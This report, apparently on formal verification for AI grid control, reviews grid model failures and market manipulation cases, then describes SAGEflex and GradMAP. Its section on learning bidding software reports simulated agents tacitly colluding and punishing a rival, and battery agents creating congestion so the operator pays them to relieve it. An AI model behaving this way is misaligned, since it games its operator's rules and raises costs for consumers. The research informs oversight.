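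On 10 August 1996, the western grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructed the event. A 500 kV line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and disconnected, and voltages in the area fell. Five minutes later, two smaller lines failed, and faulty protection began to disconnect 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power then swung back and forth between regions about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the McNary generators began to disconnect, the lines between Oregon and California opened.

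Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same sequence of events with the region's standard model. In the simulation, the swings died away, voltages did not decay, and frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as in the recordings.

| Mismatch | What was wrong in 1996 | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Simulated governors on large steam turbines raised output at once; real ones could take minutes | Switched those governors off |
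| Wrong structure | The model of the direct-current link to southern California had two terminals and simple controls; the real link had four terminals and switched between control modes | Built a detailed model |
| Wrong structure | Demand in the Northwest and Canada had a simple fixed relation to voltage | Added motors, for air conditioning and irrigation |
| Element left out | Automatic controls that raised output at three plants and put more power on stressed lines | Added them |
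| Element left out | Voltage controls at hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River | Added them |
| Hidden fault | Faulty protection at McNary | None: the disconnections were an input to the simulation |

The corrected model reproduced the instability well. Just before the grid broke up, the recorded damping was −7.6 per cent, so each swing was about 60 per cent larger than the one before. The simulation gave −6.4 per cent, or about 50 per cent growth per swing.

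This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the engineers changed the loads after the other corrections had left the simulated swings dying out too quickly. In slides published by NASPI (2013), a group that promotes synchronised grid measurements, Kosterev later warned that engineers can tune load models to explain past events, but that such models predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

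Generators are easier to test than loads. After the blackout, power plants in the west had to undergo performance tests, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

### Solar farms near Odessa

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas power station near Odessa, Texas, causing a short circuit. Protective equipment cleared it in a twentieth of a second, and the station lost 192 MW of output. Solar farms up to 200 miles away then cut their combined output by 1,112 MW, about a quarter of the solar power being generated in Texas at the time, although none had lost its connection to the grid. *Odessa Disturbance* (NERC and Texas RE, 2021) gives the causes.

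| Cause | Output lost |
|---|---|
| Phase-locked loops lost track of the voltage wave | 389 MW |
| Inverters disconnected because of high voltage | 269 MW |
| Inverters paused at low voltage, and plant controls slowed their return | 153 MW |
| Relays on one plant's internal lines reacted to high voltage | 147 MW |
| Inverters or relays reacted to a brief reading of low frequency | 69 MW |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 MW |

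The phase-locked loop failures came from one manufacturer's inverters, which could shut down for five minutes if the voltage wave suddenly shifted by 10 degrees. The high-voltage protection in the inverters reacted to spikes lasting only milliseconds. At one plant, relays on the internal lines disconnected everything, and the owner could not explain what the relays were protecting.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had studied faults of this kind, but its models had not predicted the loss. It mostly used phasor models, which could represent only one of the nine causes of disconnection that investigators had found in this and earlier events. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) models could represent eight, but only if manufacturers included the relevant protection. ERCOT had EMT models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but it had not yet validated them, and they left out elements that they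 could have contained. In ERCOT's standard tests, the submitted models of several plants did not show the disconnections.

Another omission affected voltage. ERCOT had not known that when some inverters stopped supplying current, their capacitors stayed connected and kept supplying reactive power. NERC and Texas RE calculated that 50 such inverters would supply about 40 Mvar of uncontrollable reactive power.

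On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa led to the loss of 1,711 MW of solar output and 844 MW from conventional plants. This time some inverters disconnected because their own controls drove the current above its rated limit during the fault. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* describes a software fix that went only to plants that asked for it. Each updated plant also needed a new EMT model, since a model validated before the update would not match the updated inverters.

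### Data centres in Virginia

Models of demand have had a similar problem. On 10 July 2024, a 230 kV line in Virginia developed a fault, and automatic equipment's repeated attempts to reconnect it produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power, which operators had not anticipated. NERC's *Incident Review* traced most of the loss to controls that counted dips, as those on the South Australian wind turbines had. Typically, three dips within a minute made a data centre disconnect from the grid until staff reconnected it by hand.

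NERC recommended in January 2025 that grid companies require models of how large loads respond to disturbances. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid after a fault on a single line. The first 2,970 MW left during attempts to reconnect the line. Voltage then rose, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW left. Some demand had probably returned in between, since the two figures add up to more than the total. Each loss of demand raised the voltage for the remaining consumers, as in the Iberian cascade.

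Frequency rose by only 0.09 Hz because the eastern grid is very large. By the swing equation, losing 3,800 MW of demand in Great Britain would initially raise frequency by 0.93 Hz per second at the lowest approved level of inertia.

Rules on modelling these loads have become stricter in 2026, but most are not yet in force. In its May alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with such loads. It asked planners to collect the settings of backup power supplies and to use a load model that can represent disconnection and reconnection. It also asked transmission owners to install fault recorders and to check each model against the finished building, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers running. Companies had to report their progress by August, but they face no penalty for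 ignoring the advice.

In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). This first phase covers connection rules and modelling data. Wharton (2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*) expects minimum requirements for staying connected to follow in 2027. Texas's regulator already approved such requirements in July (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

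### The fire at North Hyde

Some mismatches have causes that no network model includes. On the night of 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, and about 67,000 customers lost power, including Heathrow airport. NESO's investigation traced the fire to a bushing, the insulated fitting through which a conductor enters the transformer, and concluded that moisture had probably got in. Oil samples from July 2018 had shown moisture high enough to indicate imminent failure under the owner's guidance, but the owner did not replace the bushing.

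A network model represents a transformer by a few electrical values and a rating, all of which can be correct until the transformer fails. The N-1 rule partly makes up for this by requiring a dispatch that can survive the loss of any one transformer, whatever the cause. But the fire spread the damage beyond one transformer, and the substation lost all its supplies. To anticipate this, a verifier would have needed data on how close together the transformers stood and whether a fire in one could disable another.

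The July 2026 event in Virginia also began with equipment in poor condition. Dominion Energy, the local utility, reported in preliminary findings presented alongside Wharton's slides that badly tightened bolts had apparently overheated a joint on the line. N-1 analysis would have included the loss of the line, but predicting the consequences correctly also required knowing the data centres' settings.

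### What the validation standards test

NERC's MOD standards contain most of North America's rules on grid models. MOD-032 covers the data that equipment owners must supply. MOD-026 and MOD-027 require owners of large generators to check their models of voltage controls and governors against a test or a recorded disturbance, every ten years in the original versions. MOD-033 requires planners to compare their model of the whole network with measurements at least every two years, and to simulate a recent local disturbance if there has been one. Planners write their own guidelines for unacceptable differences.

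A grid model that passes comparison with recorded events has matched a few selected past events. If it passes five comparisons in ten years, and the five disturbances are a random sample of those the grid could face, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the model is wrong about no more than 45 per cent of such disturbances.

The Odessa investigators also found that the rules allowed known errors to persist. Under MOD-032, feedback on a model's accuracy was optional. Another standard, PRC-024, specified voltages at which protection must not disconnect a plant, but auditors checked the owner's documents rather than how the plant behaved during faults.

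In Order 901, issued in October 2023, FERC told NERC to close many of these gaps for solar, wind and battery plants. It called for standards on staying connected, recording disturbances, sharing data, validating models and studying the effects on the grid. The last of these standards are due in November 2026. In May 2025, NERC issued an alert about the performance and models of these plants. Comparing every large plant with its model after each nearby fault would be a much stronger test than one comparison every few years.

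### Can a proof allow for a wrong model?

In a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model most serious threats, or measure their starting conditions, well enough for strong guarantees. He was mainly concerned with problems much harder to model than a grid, such as biological threats. But the disturbances in Texas and Virginia show that his objection also applies to equipment whose designers know exactly how it works, if they do not share that knowledge with the grid operator.

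Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a model does not have to be exact. The proof can cover a range of possible behaviour, a runtime monitor can detect when the grid leaves that range, and engineers can correct the model after each surprise.

A wide enough range would have covered most of these events, but operators would have had to prepare for much larger losses than occurred. According to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, ERCOT planners already assume that data centres with uncertain settings disconnect if voltage falls below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that they do not return during the simulation. With this cautious assumption, planners would have predicted a large loss at the first dip in Virginia in 2024. Applying it to the two main clusters of data centres there in 2026 could have meant preparing to lose up to 6,400 MW, nearly 70 per cent more than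 actually disconnected. At Odessa in 2021, an operator who assumed that any solar farm might disconnect would have had to prepare to lose 4,533 MW, four times the actual loss. ERCOT's assumption gives owners a reason to disclose their settings, because planners will use a less pessimistic model if the owner can justify it.

The range also has to include the kinds of failure that actually occur. A range that allowed only for slower governors would not have covered the faulty protection that disconnected 13 generators at one plant in 1996.

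A runtime monitor would have been most useful in 1996. Voltages had been low for five minutes before the swings began, and the swings then lasted more than a minute, although the standard model predicted they would die away. That might have been enough time for automatic controls to reduce the flow to California. In Virginia in 2026, removing the voltage-raising equipment sooner might have prevented the second loss of demand. At Odessa in 2021, frequency reached its lowest point 3.3 seconds after the fault, so a monitor could have recorded the mismatch but not prevented the loss. At North Hyde, electrical measurements of the network would probably have given no useful warning, but the oil samples had shown warning signs almost seven years earlier.

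Correcting the model after an event is necessary but has often been too slow. NERC had reported similar solar disconnections in California since 2016, but the 2021 event still surprised ERCOT, and a larger one followed nearby a year later. In Virginia, the third large loss of data-centre demand in about two years was more than twice the size of either of the first two.

The fifth premise, that the model matches the real grid closely enough, is therefore most plausible for lines and for spinning generators that engineers test regularly. It is not yet justified for how many inverters and data centres respond to faults, unless the operator can plan for all of them disconnecting. Even a well-tested model can become wrong when an owner changes the equipment. In its alert, NERC asks planners to repeat their studies when a data centre grows or changes its settings or use. A verifier would need a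 similar rule for withdrawing a certificate when the equipment it covers changes.

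## Bidding and market manipulation outside the physical model

Generating companies declare their own prices, availability and expected output, and some can profit from misleading declarations. Dispatch software takes these declarations as inputs, so a dispatch can provably satisfy every physical limit and still result from manipulation.

### Selling power that the lines cannot carry

In Great Britain, companies trade electricity at one national price, as if the network had no limits, and NESO corrects the flows afterwards.

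In the triangular network with its 80 MW limit, node 1 can deliver only 120 MW of the 150 MW the town needs, at a cost of £50 per megawatt-hour. The town's own generator supplies the other 30 MW at £100. Suppose the national price is £75. The table shows three choices for the station's owner, who knows about the limit. All sums are per hour.

| | Sells 120 MW | Sells 150 MW, then hands back the fuel cost it saves | Sells 150 MW, then charges £40 per MWh to reduce |
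|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from sales | £9,000 | £11,250 | £11,250 |
| Payment for producing 30 MW less | none | −£1,500 | +£1,200 |
| Fuel cost | £6,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Owner's profit | £3,000 | £3,750 | £6,450 |
| Cost to consumers, including £3,000 for the town's generator | £12,000 | £12,750 | £15,450 |

In all three cases, node 1 produces 120 MW, the town's generator produces 30 MW and the direct line carries exactly 80 MW. A verifier that checked only the physics would approve all three. A verifier that checked the dispatch against the plants' true costs would also approve them, because no other dispatch within the limit costs less to produce. But consumers pay £3,450 an hour more in the last case than in the first.

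A company can also create the congestion itself. Suppose wind farms at node 1 sell 120 MW, which fills the direct line exactly. A gas plant beside them costs £90 per megawatt-hour to run, so it would lose money at a price of £75. Its owner sells 30 MW anyway, expecting the operator to cancel the delivery. The wind farms would want payment for turning down, so the operator chooses the gas plant even if its owner hands back only £20 per megawatt-hour. The owner keeps the other £55 per megawatt-hour, or £1,650 an hour, without producing the power.

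### How JP Morgan used the market software

In an early large case, an energy trading company owned by JP Morgan used 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the strategies.

The company controlled some gas plants in southern California that usually cost more to run than the market paid. In the first strategy, it bid about $90 per megawatt-hour for a plant's minimum output, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed. For output above the minimum, it bid −$30, meaning it would pay the operator to take the power. The plant looked cheap on average, so the day-ahead software scheduled it. The company then bid slightly above the market price in the real-time market, so the software turned the plant down to its minimum. California's operator guaranteed that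 scheduled plants would recover their bid prices, so it had to top up the company's revenue. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. The top-up of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382.

Other strategies exploited the plants' physical limits. The company offered cheap power for the last hours of one day. Once the software had accepted the offer, the company asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next day, when the market price was about $12. A large plant cannot stop instantly, so the software bought the expensive power while the plant slowed down. A physical verifier would have required this purchase, because it would have rejected an instant stop as impossible.

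In the Midwest, the company told MISO that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, although the true minimum was four. That bid would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if a member of MISO's staff had not overridden the software.

FERC's investigators determined that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. They also found that the company had studied the results of earlier bids and so could usually predict how the software would respond. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. It agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and give up $125 million in profits.

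An AI controller that minimises cost would have the same weakness. It would always take the cheapest combination of bids, so a company could raise its price to just below the point where the controller would choose a rival. Auditable proofs could make that point easier to find, because bidders could run a published world model and verifier themselves. According to Ofgem (2025), NESO accepted 33 million megawatt-hours of bids and offers in 2024–25. If companies learned to shift their prices by an average of £6 per megawatt-hour in their own favour, this would cost about £200 million a year and cancel the low end of the savings Ammann had in mind.

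### British rules on excessive prices

The transmission constraint licence condition forbids British generators from charging excessive prices to reduce output when the network is full. Energy Live News' *Drax agrees to pay £6.1m for breaching generation licence* (2023) reports that Drax admitted breaking it at its Cruachan pumped-storage station. Ofgem's *Investigation into SSE Generation Limited* reached a similar finding about the Foyers station, and Power Technology's *Ofgem calls for electricity generator to pay £23.6m fine* describes a case against the owner of the South Humber Bank gas plant. According to Ofgem, the owners of the Beatrice and Dorenell wind farms also accepted that they had broken the condition.

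| Plant | Type | Amount agreed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrice | Offshore wind | £33.14 million |
| South Humber Bank | Gas | £23.63 million |
| Foyers | Pumped storage | £9.78 million |
| Cruachan | Pumped storage | £6.1 million |
| Dorenell | Onshore wind | £5.53 million |

*Ofgem Opens Inquiry Into Moray East Wind Farm Over Grid Constraint Pricing* (Martinez, April 2025) reports another investigation, this one into a 950 MW wind farm off Scotland.

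A verifier could apply part of this condition by using the power flow equations to test for a constraint. Ofgem, in *Compliance of Beatrice Offshore Windfarm Limited with the TCLC*, describes a constraint as any limit on the transmission system's ability to carry the power supplied to it. Deciding whether a price is "excessive" takes judgement, and Ofgem (2024) says in its guidance that its methods and evidence may vary between investigations.

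The inflexible offers licence condition, in force since October 2023, deals with another tactic. In earlier winters, some companies cancelled a power station's planned output shortly before the evening peak. Once stopped, the station could not restart for hours, so the operator often had little choice but to pay a very high price to keep it running. The condition covers stations that must stay off for more than an hour. Their owners may not seek an excessive benefit after cancelling planned output during the operational day, which starts at 5 a.m.

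On 8 January 2025, the low-wind day mentioned earlier, NESO paid just over £19 million to three gas plants. The owners of two of them had said before the operational day began at 5 a.m. that the plants would stop at about 1 p.m., and NESO paid between £2,900 and £5,750 per megawatt-hour to keep them on. Ofgem considered some of the prices extremely high but found no breach, because the owners had given notice before 5 a.m. It also agreed that NESO had held enough reserve to meet the security standard. A program that checked only the security standard and the 5 a.m. rule would have approved all of this.

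Ofgem had considered a wider rule in 2023 but worried that plants under repair would have less reason to return quickly when the grid needed them. Its review found that the condition had moderated prices after short-notice cancellations. The results were mixed for plants whose owners had announced a day ahead that they would not run.

### Overstated wind forecasts

When NESO tells a wind farm to cut its output, the payment depends on how much the owner said the farm would produce. Owners therefore gain by overstating output, as Bloomberg's reporters explained on BNN Bloomberg (2024). Their investigation covered 30 million market records, according to Energy Voice. AGCC's *Ofgem opens investigation into windfarm behaviour* reports that 40 of the 121 wind farms studied had overstated their output by at least 10 per cent, and 27 by at least 20 per cent. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims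 of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* puts the cost at close to £51 million since 2018.

Beatrice's forecasts were 6 to 10 per cent too high over 11 months, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*, and Dorenell's were about 26 per cent too high over several years, according to Energy Voice. However, both owners paid Ofgem because their prices were excessive, not because of their forecasts.

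Statistics can show that a wind farm's forecasts are biased, but not why. Suppose the farm's honest errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 15 per cent of output. Over 1,000 independent half-hours, the average error would almost never exceed 1.5 per cent, so chance would not explain an average overstatement of 10 per cent, but a poor model of the turbines could.

The Grid Code requires each notification to be the company's best estimate. NESO set fixed accuracy thresholds for onshore and offshore wind farms in February 2025. In September 2026, NESO extended accuracy monitoring to every unit in the Balancing Mechanism, with separate thresholds for intermittent units.

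The alleged overpayments are small compared with the total cost of turning down wind farms. That cost had reached £1.51 billion in 2026 by early October, according to Octopus Energy figures reported in *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026). Accurate forecasts would have left most of that cost unchanged.

### Software that learns to bid

Companies increasingly use software to choose their bids. This software might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals coordinate to raise prices without an agreement.

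*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a seven-node grid in 18 combinations of demand, costs and line limits. In each combination, AI agents bid against one another 100,000 times, learning from their own output and profit and the price at every node. Prices ended modestly above the competitive level when the lines had no limits, and much further above it when they did.

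High prices alone do not show collusion, because a generator near a full line may face little competition. The researchers therefore picked three cases with high prices and forced one generator in each to seek the highest immediate profit. In two cases, rivals lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids, a pattern that resembles punishment. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' memory and nearly all the weight they gave to future profits, but bids did not consistently fall. Line limits therefore explained part of the high prices even in these two cases. In the third case, rivals did not punish the generator.

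In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested learning agents on a 29-node model of Great Britain with 66 generators. The agents learned to bid about 1.5 times their costs in the day-ahead market. No generator could have earned more by raising its bid alone, although all of them together could have. The prices therefore look more like ordinary market power than collusion. In the balancing market, where a generator that asked for more tended to lose output to its rivals, bids fell to between 1.04 and 1.40 times cost, depending on the learning method. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a 39-node simulation in which prices also fell towards competitive levels during training.

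Some of Pan and colleagues' agents, which ran batteries on a local network, learned to create congestion that the network's operator then paid them to relieve. Their planned charging put more load on a busy line, so the operator had to buy more relief. With 24 such agents, the share of hours in which it bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the operator excluded this charging from its estimate of how much relief it needed.

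Critics doubt that simulated collusion would carry over to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most experiments use a method called Q-learning, which few companies may use for pricing. It also cites a study in which collusion broke down when agents moved from their training environment to the market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a different method, but they tested their agents in the same market used for training. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's bids could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share.

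Language models may cope better with unfamiliar markets than simpler learning software does. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that a language model traded more than such software in the early rounds of simulated local auctions. The model also kept trading well when conditions changed, though these results do not show that it would collude.

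The strongest evidence comes from Australia's electricity market, where two software systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) recalculated market results to see what each battery's owner would have earned by offering more power during the evening peak. Batteries gave up profitable sales when those sales would have reduced the profits of rival owners' batteries that used the same software. Grouping batteries by shared software explained the bids better than any of 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software.

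The effect appeared only where one provider's software ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity that was bid close to the market price. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year, assuming that all other bids stay the same. His evidence comes from the bids, so it does not show whether anyone designed the software to protect rivals' profits.

### What a specification can cover

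Even if a specification cannot prevent manipulation, it can limit the cost. In the triangular network, a rule could make the station's owner hand back at least £45 for each megawatt-hour the station does not produce. Selling the extra 30 MW would then bring in at most £900 an hour instead of £3,450. The rule needs a reliable estimate of the station's costs, and a rule that is too strict could discourage companies from making plants available in a shortage.

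A verifier could also search for the most profitable false bid. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou computed a generator's best bid, given its rivals' bids, by solving a mixed-integer program. Researchers solve the same kind of problem to find a neural network's worst output. Before adopting a controller, an operator could use such a search to prove the maximum that any one company could gain by misstating its costs. The search would be much harder if it had to cover strategies that run over several days, like JP Morgan's, or companies that act together.

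Market rules can remove some incentives for manipulation. If each node had its own price, the price at node 1 would fall to £50 and its owner would gain nothing by selling power that the lines could not carry. But JP Morgan's strategies worked in markets with local prices, because the company exploited payments outside those prices. Britain is keeping its national price. According to Cornwall Insight's *Comment on NESO’s Reformed National Pricing proposal*, NESO wants to fix incentives to increase constraints, and its proposals include new requirements for output notifications. NESO could also pay wind farms according to an independent estimate of what they could have produced, which would remove the reward for overstating it. Angus MacNeil, then chairman of the House of Commons energy committee, suggested using AI for such predictions, according to AGCC.

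Surveillance is still necessary because companies find strategies that regulators did not anticipate. California ISO's own market monitoring helped detect JP Morgan's bids, according to its *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). Even so, the company began 10 of its 12 strategies during the investigation. FERC's rule bans manipulation in general, on the grounds that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

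A program can flag a bid that loses money at market prices, or a false minimum running time if engineers have measured the true one. But FERC's rule also requires proof of intent, which depends on evidence such as internal documents and what traders told the market monitors. Intent is even harder to prove when software learns a strategy that nobody chose. For shared bidding software, a regulator could instead limit the share of capacity that one provider controls, and a program can check that limit without evidence of intent.

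## Local networks and millions of small devices

Power stations have to tell NESO what they plan to produce, but nobody submits a plan for a car charger or a heat pump. Millions of these devices are joining local distribution networks, which are harder to model than the transmission network. ARIA still funded a pilot there. The pilot's software comes much closer to keeping voltages within their limits than software that uses only prices, but nobody has proved that it will keep them there.

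### Why a street is hard to model

Alternating current travels on three wires, called phases, with their waves a third of a cycle apart. On transmission lines the phases carry nearly equal power, so engineers can usually model them as one. Most British homes use only one phase, so the phases of a street cable can carry very different loads. A street cable's resistance is also usually larger than its reactance, which rules out the DC model.

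Operators often have poor records of their local networks. They may not know which phase a home is on, or which switches join one street's cable to the next, and few cables have meters along their length. A home with unregistered solar panels looks like a home that uses little electricity, until a cloud passes and the home draws its full demand from the grid. Australia has a lot of rooftop solar, and Allens' *National electricity and gas rules update* (2026) describes the activity of consumers' devices on the low-voltage network there as largely invisible.

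People's habits also matter more on a small network. If each home's demand varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its average, the standard deviation of total demand is 18 per cent of its average for 30 homes and 0.1 per cent for a million.

### How car charging lowers the voltage

Most local networks are radial, meaning that cables branch out from a substation without forming loops. Convex relaxations can be exact on such networks, and there is a simple approximation for the voltage along a cable:

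V₂ ≈ V₁ − (rP + xQ) / V₀

A section has resistance r and reactance x, and it carries real power P and reactive power Q to everything beyond it. V₁ is the voltage at the end nearer the substation, V₂ is the voltage at the other end, and V₀ is the nominal voltage. The voltage drops across the sections along a route add up.

Suppose 30 homes at the end of a cable are split equally across its three phases. The substation supplies 240 volts, each wire has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, and reactive power is negligible. In the evening each home uses 1.5 kW, so each phase carries 15 kW and the voltage at the homes is 240 − 0.1 × 15,000/230, or 233.5 volts. British homes should receive at least 216.2 volts.

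If five homes on each phase charge a car at 7 kW, each phase carries 50 kW and the voltage falls to 218.3 volts. With six cars on each phase it falls to 215.2 volts, which is below the limit. The approximation slightly overestimates the voltage because it ignores the extra current that devices draw at low voltage. The exact equations give 217.0 volts for five cars on each phase, so a proof based on the approximation would need a margin.

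The voltage drops much further if the cars are all on one phase. Balanced currents cancel in the neutral wire, which carries current back to the substation, but unbalanced ones do not, so the neutral adds its own voltage drop. If the neutral also has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, three cars on one phase lower that phase to 215.2 volts. The street can therefore charge 15 cars if they are spread evenly across the phases, but an operator who doesn't know which phase each charger is on can guarantee room for only two.

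### Central dispatch and learning agents

Having one computer dispatch every device could avoid such problems, but Keren, Essayeh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* that this would need meters everywhere, continuous communication and calculations that become intractable as the network grows. Owners may also object to an outside company controlling their heating.

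Oxford's researchers call central dispatch "infeasible", which may be too strong. If 30 million homes each sent a kilobyte of data every half-hour, the total would be 17 megabytes a second, which is easy to handle, and each local network could have its own calculation. Control every second would raise the total to 30 gigabytes a second and would rely on home internet connections that sometimes fail. The case against central dispatch is therefore strongest for fast control and for devices whose owners will not share data.

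Multi-agent reinforcement learning gives each device its own software agent, which learns by trial and error. In the usual arrangement, the agents train together in a simulator using information about the whole network, and each then acts alone on local measurements. Keren and colleagues point out that most tests have been small and relied on strong simplifying assumptions, so it is unclear how well the agents would perform outside those tests.

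### SAGEflex and GradMAP

Oxford's SAGEflex project, funded by ARIA, was meant to make such agents safe enough for industry to use. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project was scheduled to run from February 2025 to May 2026 under Thomas Morstyn, a power systems engineer, with the AI researcher Jakob Foerster. The team planned to write a graded series of test problems and rigorous safety specifications, and to build a platform for training and comparing agents. It would then extend the platform to work with ARIA's gatekeeper and find out what the gatekeeper needed from a grid application.

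PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, lists a training method called GradMAP as the first of two key outputs. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) used the method to train 1,000 agents on a standard test network of 123 nodes. The agents controlled 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators. Each agent had its own neural network, which had only 16 hidden units and took eight local quantities as input, including the time, the electricity price, the state of the agent's device and the voltage at its connection.

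GradMAP uses the three-phase AC equations to calculate how a small change in each device's power would affect the worst voltage, whereas most reinforcement learning treats the grid as a black box that returns a score. It adjusts the agents accordingly and keeps raising the penalty for breaking limits until they stop. The calculation is slow, so GradMAP reuses each result for up to 80 adjustments and discourages the agents from straying far from the behaviour for which it was calculated. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor.

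| Method compared with GradMAP | Result with 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| GradMA, which recalculates the effects for every adjustment | Similar cost and violations, but 3 to 5 times slower |
| GradMA-RPO, which limits changes in the probabilities of actions | Learned to respect limits quickly, but costs later rose |
| IPPO, a standard black-box method | Did not learn effectively |
| MAPPO, a black-box method with a shared evaluator | Needed too much computation to run |
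| Fixed rules, with no learning | GradMAP cost about 12 per cent less over 31 test days |

GradMAP does not guarantee that voltages stay within limits. On the test day that Zhou and colleagues show in detail, the limit was 5 per cent above or below nominal. Agents trained only on prices let one phase rise 8.62 per cent above nominal. Agents also trained on voltage limits reduced that peak to 5.95 per cent, removing about three-quarters of the excess, but costs were 6 per cent higher. Training against a stricter limit might have removed the rest on that day, but it would not have proved that voltages would stay within limits on other days.

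A verifier could probably bound one agent's behaviour quite easily, because the agent's neural network is so small. But to guarantee the voltage, the verifier would have to analyse all 1,000 agents and the power flow equations together.

### Data centres as fast reserve

The project's second output concerns very large consumers. An AI data centre could help stop a fall in frequency by briefly using less power. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that pausing and restarting the training of a large language model can take more than a minute. Lowering the power limit on each graphics processor, which makes it compute more slowly, usually takes less than a second. Manufacturers typically allow a limit as low as about half of full power.

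Oxford University Innovation's licensing page, *GridFlexDC*, states that a 1,000 MW data centre in Great Britain could provide 500 MW of response and earn £17 million a year. It puts the computing delay at only 0.08 per cent, because the grid seldom needs the response. The hardware tests in Zhou's *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres* were far smaller. A single processor, and then a group of 50, followed a changing power target with updates every half-second.

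These performance figures are not formally guaranteed. A guarantee would have to cover how busy the data centre is, because processors already running at 70 per cent of full power can cut power by only another 20 per cent. It would also have to cover the data centre's own protection, because if a fault made the whole site switch to backup power, the grid would lose 1,000 MW of demand instead of 500.

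*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a London trial in which a data centre cut its power by up to 40 per cent in under a minute after a simulated dispatch command. Such cuts are useful for balancing, but they may be too slow at low inertia, when frequency can reach its limit within two seconds.

### Safe devices and safe networks

Other methods do guarantee that certain limits hold, and they differ in whether they protect the device or the network it shares with others.

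A dynamic operating envelope is a limit on how much power a home may import or export, which the network operator changes over time. Australian operators developed envelopes mainly for rooftop solar. If each of the ten homes on one phase of the example street exports 4 kW at noon, and the homes on the other phases do the same, the voltage rises to 257 volts, above the British maximum of 253. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Dynamic Operating Envelope Policy in the National Electricity Market* (2022) explains that operators used to manage such voltage rises by upgrading the network or setting fixed, often low, export limits.

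Envelopes let homes export more when the network has room. Endeavour Energy announced in *Flexible exports* that envelopes would become the default for eligible new and upgraded solar systems from November 2026, with exports of up to 10 kW per phase most of the time. Import limits, which matter for car charging, are less developed. The regulator left them out of its guidance because they needed further analysis, and AER (2024) calls them a "formative area". However, Energex's *Upcoming Basic Offer for Dynamic Connections* (2026) includes them in an offer planned for Queensland in April 2026.

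An envelope protects the network only if the operator calculates it for every combination of use. On the example street, each home could safely draw an extra 4 kW if all of them did so. But if only the homes on one phase used this allowance, current in the neutral wire would cause their voltage to fall to 199 volts. An allowance safe in every case would be only 2 kW per home. The guarantee also assumes that the network model and the forecasts of other demand are right, and that devices stay within their limits.

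A feasibility-enforcing layer protects the device instead. Li, Ruda and Mohammadi, in *LOOP-MAC*, added one to the neural networks that schedule groups of batteries, car chargers and other equipment. It takes the network's proposed schedule y, measured from a schedule z₀ known to be safe, and shrinks it if necessary:

safe schedule = z₀ + y / max(1, ψ(y))

Here ψ(y) measures how far the proposal goes relative to the limits. For a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW, with z₀ equal to zero, if the neural network outputs a proposal of 8 kW, ψ is 1.6 and the layer returns 5 kW. The schedule meets the device's limits however badly the neural network has learned, provided that linear equations describe the device correctly.

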